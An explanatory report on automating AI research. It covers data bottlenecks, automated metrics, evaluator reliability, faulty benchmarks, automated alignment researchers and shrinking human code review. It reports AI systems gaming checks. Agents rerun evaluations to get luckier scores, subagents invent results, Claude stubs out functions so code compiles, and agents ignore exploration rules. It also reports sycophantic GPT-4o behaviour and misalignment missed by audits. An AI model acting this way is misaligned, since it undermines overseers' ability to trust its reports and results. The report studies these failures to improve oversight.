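Chips have become much harder to improve, yet research on them has one of the highest returns on record. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same 18-fold rise in research effort that 80,000 Hours gives. That rise was spread over about 20 doublings, so each needed only about 15% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

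Eth and Davidson cite similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but say both may be somewhat too high. A loop in which better chips did all the research on better chips would accelerate even if the true return were half of either figure.

The size of the return depends on what counts as research. Erdil and colleagues report criticism that Bloom's conclusions change under other reasonable measures of research effort, especially for chips. They also reanalysed Bloom's data on productivity in the whole US economy. Their r of 0.25 was close to his 0.32, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 66 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect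 of extra research from that of ideas getting harder to find. They think similar doubts apply to the other industries Bloom studied.

Bostrom was right that developers could at first get more computing power by buying it. They have now bought so much that they have to wait for factories, as he expected of a very large project. His ratio doesn't include delay, so it can't show how much this wait slows the feedback loop. Hardware's loop could be the slowest even if its recalcitrance were the lowest of any channel.

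### Whether data will run short

Bostrom expected that an AI would improve quickly once it could read, because it could learn from humanity's stock of writing. Language models did gain a great deal from that writing, but developers used much of the best public text before any model could replace a human researcher. That gain won't be available again when AI takes over AI research.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and data, so it doesn't require an ever larger supply of data, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments. Better data is harder to get. Companies currently improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly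 paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for longer or by setting itself hard problems with answers it can check.

New techniques have another drawback, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Models handle transformers well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invents a replacement, the only material on it may be a few papers by that AI. Today's models learn poorly from so few examples, so they might be worse at research on the new design than on the old one. Developers could have AI write a lot of training material on the new design, but that would take time and computing power.

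Forethought mainly argues that data problems slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 8, 6 and 4.5 months. If poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

The conclusion depends on the percentage of extra time staying about the same. In this example, progress would stop speeding up if the extra time rose from 50% at the first step to 100% at the second and about 167% at the third, because every step would then take 12 months. The percentage could grow if each generation needed much longer to produce data better than its own work, or fall if new training methods needed fewer examples. Forethought also says that better data may account for much of the measured progress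 in algorithms. If so, past estimates of r include gains from human expertise that won't continue in the same way.

Forethought is more worried about computing power. Algorithms might improve half as fast if developers couldn't keep using more computing power for training, which would halve r and could easily prevent an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a cut of about that size.

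In contrast, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Skills such as running a huge computing cluster or choosing good experiments depend on experience that nobody has written down. Reed thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough material would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years.

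A shortage of human experts already limits some AI training. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning environments for leading AI companies, including environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing these requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says few are available to hire. His company sells this expertise, so he has an interest in calling it scarce, but he also knows the work first-hand.

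Some knowledge also has to come from the physical world. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself because a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because developers have to test them safely on real roads.

The shortage is therefore more serious in some channels than in others. AI research has an advantage over driving because a laboratory can watch its own AI at work, find the AI's mistakes and test proposed solutions in experiments. That makes Forethought's argument fairly convincing for coding and small training experiments. It is weaker for research judgement, where testing a decision may require a training run lasting months, and for chip manufacture, where other companies have most of the experience.

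### Friction inside research organisations

The estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity, but a laboratory also has to organise that effort. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects this to slow progress and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI will become central to its own development, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

His main reason is that a laboratory can't usefully direct thousands of agents at one problem. A researcher gets a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a project, but few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Having AI manage the agents may not help much, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas.

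Lambert compares this with Amdahl's law, a rule about running programs on many processors. If a share f of the work can be divided among n workers, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/n)

When 90% of the work can be divided among workers, 10 workers make it about 5 times as fast and 100 make it about 9 times as fast. No number of workers can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes the same amount of time.

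He thinks competition for computing power within a company is a smaller but permanent limit. Large experiments are expensive, and he expects human managers to keep deciding which ones to pay for. He also agrees with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

Lambert bases these views on his experience of training models and gives no measurements. They also depend on how long part of the work stays undivided. If people always have to do a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10 times. That limit rises to 100 times if better AI cuts their share to a hundredth.

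Tadepalli's return on capability measures how quickly AI is reducing the human share, and his estimate of 3.45 suggests that the reduction is easily fast enough. But the estimate comes from 96 METR tasks with known working times for skilled people. These tasks are clearly defined, so the estimate may be weak evidence about work that requires balancing many goals at once, which is the part of research Lambert thinks will remain with people.

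At least one company has better internal evidence. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, recorded how much staff time each takes and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only the totals, which don't show which tasks still need people.

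## Development decisions already made by automated metrics

Laboratories' accounts of how they build models show which decisions already depend on automated metrics. Software acts on some of these metrics directly, while people look at others before deciding. The entries below are in the order the decisions arise.

| Decision | Number used | Where a person can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A quality score for each document | When setting the cut-off |
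| Mixing data sources | Results of small trial models | Before the full run starts |
| Tuning settings | Loss, or results in live tests | When choosing which settings to try |
| Restarting a failed run | A jump in the loss, or a hardware alarm | By stopping the run to look for the cause |
| Rewarding answers | A grader's or reward model's score | By changing the reward between versions |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Benchmark scores and win rates | Before deployment |
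| Blocking a release | Regression and safety tests | At the launch review |
| Comparing versions live | Differences in users' behaviour | At launch, or afterwards by a rollback |

### From raw text to a finished model

Developers usually collect text from the web and filter out what looks useless, often with a *quality classifier*, a model that scores each document. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared classifiers by training a model with 1 billion weights on the text each one selected, then ranking the trained models on benchmarks. The best filter for a model of that size may be wrong for a larger one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models benefit from supposedly poor text if trained for long enough.

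Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the later decisions, covering 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software picked training data from users' conversations, discarding near-duplicates and limiting any one character to 3% of the total. For other training examples, models wrote several answers to the same message, and software kept the highest-scoring answer if it passed a threshold. People had chosen both the 3% limit and the threshold.

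Meta mixed this data with safety examples and with older data that preserved the model's general skills. Nie and colleagues say they tuned the proportions carefully, but don't say how. Developers often choose data by training small models on the alternatives, and the settings of those small runs can affect the choice. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends using a very low learning rate in these runs, so that each update changes the weights only slightly.

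Live results can decide the settings of the main run too. Meta switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm after it produced more engagement in tests on users. Software can also choose settings by itself. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks adjusting the data and settings for post-training a 30-billion-weight model. Nobody approved its choices. Its entry scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87.

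Restarting a failed run takes less judgement. Software can reload the last checkpoint if a machine breaks down, or an earlier one if the loss suddenly jumps. An engineer may still need to stop the run, because a restart won't repair faulty data or code.

For rewards, Meta trained a model on pairs of answers that people had compared. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

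1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A response that scores one point higher than another on the reward model has a 73% chance of being preferred. Nobody can approve every reward in a reinforcement learning run, so people intervene by correcting the reward model or its training data before the next version.

Meta chose checkpoints partly by *win rate*, the share of messages for which the reward model preferred the new version's answer to the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time on users' messages. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on users' messages but only 43.7% on messages from internal testing. When Meta released it, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the reward model's scores without making the answers more engaging. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

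### Release gates and live tests

Meta deploys only versions that pass automated safety checks and a review in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This process can miss faults that its tests don't cover. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction did not lower any score in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

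Anthropic's pre-release audits have missed worse problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic says the audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by permitted means.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic for a week. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them, though neither measure shows whether the conversations benefited users.

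### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trusted a live test too much when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

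Before the release, the model did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' vague doubts against the good test results and decided to launch.

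The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and live tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it used feedback.

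The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgment. That is a fair criticism of the launch decision, but the testers hadn't identified the fault either, and a good sycophancy test might have found it without them. People also made the final decision, so requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent the release.

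### Why the evaluator limits every loop

An automated loop keeps the changes that score well, so it can improve a system only as far as its evaluator can distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes each improve a model by 1%, the other 90 each make it 0.5% worse, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. The loop then keeps 9 good changes, which raise performance by about 9%, and 18 bad ones, which lower it by about 9%, so the model doesn't improve however quickly the loop runs.

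If good proposals become rarer, the same loop makes the model worse. With an evaluator that accepted only 5% of bad proposals, the loop would keep improving the model until fewer than about 3% of proposals were good. A loop therefore needs a stricter evaluator as good proposals become harder to find.

Chen and colleagues divide evaluators into four levels, from most to least reliable:

1. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers accept only what follows from their rules, so a loop that uses one can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof.
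2. Tests, compilers and benchmarks give reliable results for the cases they cover, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. AI judges and reward models can score work that has no definite answer. One well-known study found that AI judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers and their own work. If training pushes a reward model's score too high, real quality eventually falls, as it did with Meta's version 12.
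4. Self-assessment relies on signals such as a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. It costs little, but can reward the mistakes a model is most confident about.

The less reliable evaluators cover more kinds of work. A model can score almost anything, including conversations, which a proof checker can't assess. Chen and colleagues find that loops with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

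One experiment in the survey tested the bottom level directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

Even the best evaluator can't make up for a badly chosen goal. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody needs, and a feedback loop can keep making progress on a question that no longer matters. AI judges are also not yet good at assessing research plans. In a test based on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, twelve leading models consistently overestimated how sound the research was.

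### Picking the best of 100 equal candidates

Even with a good evaluator, the top score among many candidates is partly luck, as in the earlier example of 60 equal scaffolds. Suppose a laboratory has 100 checkpoints that are all equally good, each with a 70% chance of solving any task. It tests each one on 500 tasks. If all the results are independent, the standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points

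The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If 100 checkpoints each have a true score of 70% and measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the best will score about 70 + 2.51 × 2.05 = 75.1%. The laboratory sees a gain of 5.1 points that is entirely noise. The false gain would be about 3.2 points with 10 checkpoints and 6.6 with 1,000.

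Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.05²) = 2.28 points for the measured scores, and the winner leads the average by 2.51 × 2.28 = 5.7 points. The genuine share of that lead is 1² / 2.28², or 19%, which is about 1.1 points. Picking the winner is still sensible, but a laboratory that took the 5.7 points at face value would badly overestimate how fast its loop was working. Testing the winner again on 500 new tasks would give an unbiased estimate of its true score.

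### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Retesting doesn't help if the tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 to replace a less reliable set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

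Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If they can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions, which they had presumably seen in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore come from remembering more of the benchmark rather than from programming better.

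OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, five to each, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

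A score of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete programs, though others reject correct ones. A loop that selected changes by their scores on these tasks could discard a real improvement and keep a change that merely suited the tests.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's earlier experiment with weak supervisors gave Claude agents one research problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each, they looked for a way to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

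Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour, with 1 as a perfect score. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

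A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one of them unimproved. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

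For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. These figures overstate the difference, because the 85% averages the winning methods from several runs, one with more than 150 attempts, while the 20% averages six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and because picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflated the agents' results.

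The check on general abilities was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because the evaluator used only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent tried to exploit the weakness in the best-of-100 example by retesting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three.

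In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the 65% figure is probably somewhat inflated. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

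People chose the behaviours, the benchmarks and the rules, but within those limits the agents needed little direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own. This is good evidence for automating the search for solutions to well-measured problems, but it provides little evidence about problems that have no benchmark yet.

### Metrics and human judgement

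Metrics have a clear advantage when there are many candidates. No group of reviewers could have tested 1,601 training methods by hand in a few days each. Software also applies the same test to every candidate, whoever proposed it, which should reduce favouritism when teams compete for computing power, though a team can still argue for the metric that suits its own method. Blind review can make human judgement fairer too, as when Google's engineers ranked chip layouts without knowing where they came from.

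Human reviewers also make many mistakes. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faulty ones still got through. Later reviewers needed several rounds to find them.

The best argument for human judgement is that people can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it. GPT-4o's testers did this, though only vaguely. Interconnects similarly argues that agents will struggle with research because the range of possible ideas is so wide and the goal so hard to define. Researchers sometimes have to decide that a measure no longer matters.

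OpenAI's new rule seems a reasonable compromise, since it lets testers' doubts block a release that has good scores. The added delay matters more when the loop is short. A day of hands-on testing would hardly delay a flagship model that takes months to build, but it would stretch Cursor's five-hour cycle to 29 hours. A company with a loop that fast would probably have to approve most versions on metrics alone and have people examine only a sample.

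## What code changes and research notes show a human reviewer

A person checking an AI-made change to a program usually starts with the *diff*, a list of the lines the change adds and removes. The invented diff below alters a program that trains a language model. A minus sign marks an old line, and a plus sign marks its replacement.

```diff
- learning_rate = 0.0003
+ learning_rate = 0.0006
- texts = remove_duplicates(texts)
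+ texts = remove_duplicates(texts, similarity=0.8)
```

A reviewer can see at once that the learning rate has doubled, so each update will change the model's weights more. The program will also now treat two texts as duplicates if they are at least 80% alike. The diff doesn't show the old limit because it's in a file that hasn't changed. A careful reviewer would look it up and might find that it was 95%.

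Running the program shows how many texts the new similarity limit removes and whether a small model learns faster. Even if the data shrinks by a tenth and the loss falls slightly, the change could make the model worse at fixing bugs. A faulty program and its corrected version are often more than 80% alike, so the training data may now contain only one of each pair. Nobody would notice the decline without testing the model on bugs.

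A short run also can't show whether the higher learning rate would make a large model's training unstable after several weeks. The reviewer has to judge that from experience or wait for the full run.

### Faults that passed every test

Some faults are visible in the diff but easy to miss. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Claude rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The new version passed the whole test suite before he merged it, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the rewrite and then broke.

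One regression came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The line checked the result of an operation that added a file to a list Bun needs for updating web pages while a developer edits them. Zig ran the operation in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes this type of check, and everything inside it, from the version that users receive. The line therefore worked in the development version, but some users' pages stopped updating properly.

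Another regression appeared only at large scale. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment calling the value a stand-in. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was enough for the tests but too few for some real projects.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

As AI writes more code, reviewers have less time to notice such details. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

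By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and its average developer was opening 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5.

The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many obvious faults would have forced developers to undo or repair more work.

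But the way the company reviewed code had changed too.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. Because human review had also fallen, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without it. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so it can miss a fault in a rarely used feature for months. It can also fall while failures increase, because reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than other changes. He and colleagues add that neither measure covers how hard the code will be to maintain.

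After accounting for size, AI-authored changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging and received 9% more comments, though they went through about the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

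Public projects show a similar shift away from human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that, in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code.

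### What the 80% figure leaves out

By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, but that figure doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code. In March 2025, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later doubted that the prediction had come true even inside Anthropic.

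Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. Many of them think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people. Corrections could have fallen because the code is better or because people check it less. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an engineer who asks for corrections may not understand the code either, since they can keep asking for another attempt until the output works without reading the code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

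Claude rewrote Bun much faster than one person could read the code. The rewrite added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, under one supervising engineer. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, reading those lines once would take about 2,520 hours. Reading the original program's 535,496 lines of Zig would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute's output would have taken more than three hours to read.

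Sumner therefore spent much of his time checking the review process. Two separate copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of new code. Sumner checked whether they caught differences between the old and new programs, and read a lot of the code side by side himself. He also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language so it worked on both versions.

Nineteen regressions in a million lines is about one per 53,000 lines, though that counts only the ones people had found by July, when the new version was still a preview. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge. A rewrite is also unusually easy to check because the old program defines the correct behaviour, whereas a reviewer of the invented training change can't use the old model to tell how the new one should turn out.

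### How many faults reviewers catch

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs before release, so the test shows that AI can catch faults that people miss, but not whether it catches more than they do overall.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and human reviewers catch 80 of them. If AI would catch 7 of the other 20, human and AI review together would find at least 87. If AI replaces the human reviewers, the total could be anywhere from 7 to 87, because Anthropic's test leaves out the faults that people had already caught. The test also leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

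In the Bun rewrite, AI review caught one fault and missed another. In the first, a piece of code handed memory to another program to close later, then freed it immediately. The other program would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer found the fault. The fault that AI review missed, the check that disappeared from users' versions, reached the finished program.

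Some changes pass an automatic check even though no maintainer would accept them. Early in the rewrite, Sumner wanted all the code to compile, and Claude got it to compile partly by putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says both problems stopped within hours. Workarounds are harder to spot without the long comments, so this rule depends on reviewers recognising a workaround that has no comment.

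### Plans, logs and papers written by agents

Research produces more than code. An agent that runs experiments also leaves written records, and each can mislead a reviewer in a different way.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent set out to do | Whether it did so |
| Log | Which commands ran and what they returned | Whether the experiment was worth running |
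| Written reasoning | Reasons the model put into words | Anything else that affected its decision |
| Paper | The agent's claims and chosen evidence | Failed attempts and unexplored ideas |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could produce good research from start to finish. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data going into a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for chips.

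The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. Human help was limited to matters such as a scaffold bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A reviewer who looked only at the code and logs would have seen mostly competent work. The serious mistakes were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

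The plans were a poor guide to what the agents did. The agent studying personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some promising results from the first one, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them.

Criticism made the papers more cautious but not much better. An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Each qualification may have been accurate, but David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found its prose so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

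Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' raw output and code. They found no evidence that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but they found five cases in which a subagent, which carries out part of a job for the main agent, had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

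This experiment is small. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. Another run on the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's scaffold, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested the strongest models.

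### Why a fluent account can be wrong

A language model can write a clear account of an experiment even when the account is wrong. On a long job, an agent may also write its final paper from earlier summaries because the original records no longer fit in its context window. A mistake in one summary can then end up in the paper.

Asking the model to revise the report may improve its prose more than its accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised drafts of literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and they improved how well the translations conveyed the original meaning less, and less consistently. This finding may not apply to research reports, but a report that reads more smoothly without being more accurate would be harder to review.

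A reviewer can use a log to check whether an agent ran a test three times, but not whether the model's written reasoning gives the true reason for a decision, because that reasoning is more text from the same model. One partial test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model follows it without mentioning it. Reasoning models have failed such tests, which shows that their written reasoning left something out. Even when a model passes, its reasoning may still be incomplete in other ways.

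### Making the work easier to check

Smaller changes are easier to understand, but splitting up a change doesn't reduce the total reading. The Bun rewrite consisted of about 6,500 saved steps, averaging about 155 lines of the finished program each. Reading one step might take less than half an hour, but reading all of them would take more than a year of full-time work. A series of reasonable steps can also gradually change a program in ways nobody intended. Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Casserini and colleagues arguing that comparing lines of code misses this drift.

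Reproducible logs take an agent little effort to keep and make invented results easier to catch, but they are less useful against poor judgement. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, and the researchers still rejected the papers.

An independent rerun is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the agent's account, but it can cost as much as the original experiment. A laboratory could rerun a random sample instead. If a share q of an agent's reports are wrong and the laboratory reruns m of them, its chance of finding at least one wrong report is

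1 − (1 − q)^m

If 5% of reports are wrong, a reviewer who reruns 20 randomly chosen experiments has a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong report, and a reviewer who reruns 60 has a 95% chance. Sampling can expose an agent that often misreports, though most of the errors would go undetected. It suits five-minute experiments much better than a three-month pretraining run.

Formal proofs can save people from reading code line by line. A proof checker confirms that a program meets a written specification, so the reviewer can focus on whether the specification is right. Writing a specification can be a lot of work, and no proof can establish that a new training method will produce a more useful model.

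Rust's compiler gives a limited version of this benefit. It rules out several common memory errors except in sections marked "unsafe", which contain about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. Reading those sections at 400 lines an hour would take about 68 hours, compared with 1,950 for the whole program. A reviewer would sometimes have to read the surrounding code too. The compiler also can't catch mistakes such as the check that disappeared from users' versions.

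AI summaries cost little and may be the only practical way to get an overview of a very large change. But a person who reads the summary first may accept its explanation and overlook what the code does. Sumner avoided this by showing his AI reviewers the diff but none of the reasoning behind it. A human reviewer could similarly read a sample of the code before the summary. Having another copy of the same model write the summary gives less protection, since both copies may misunderstand the code in the same way.

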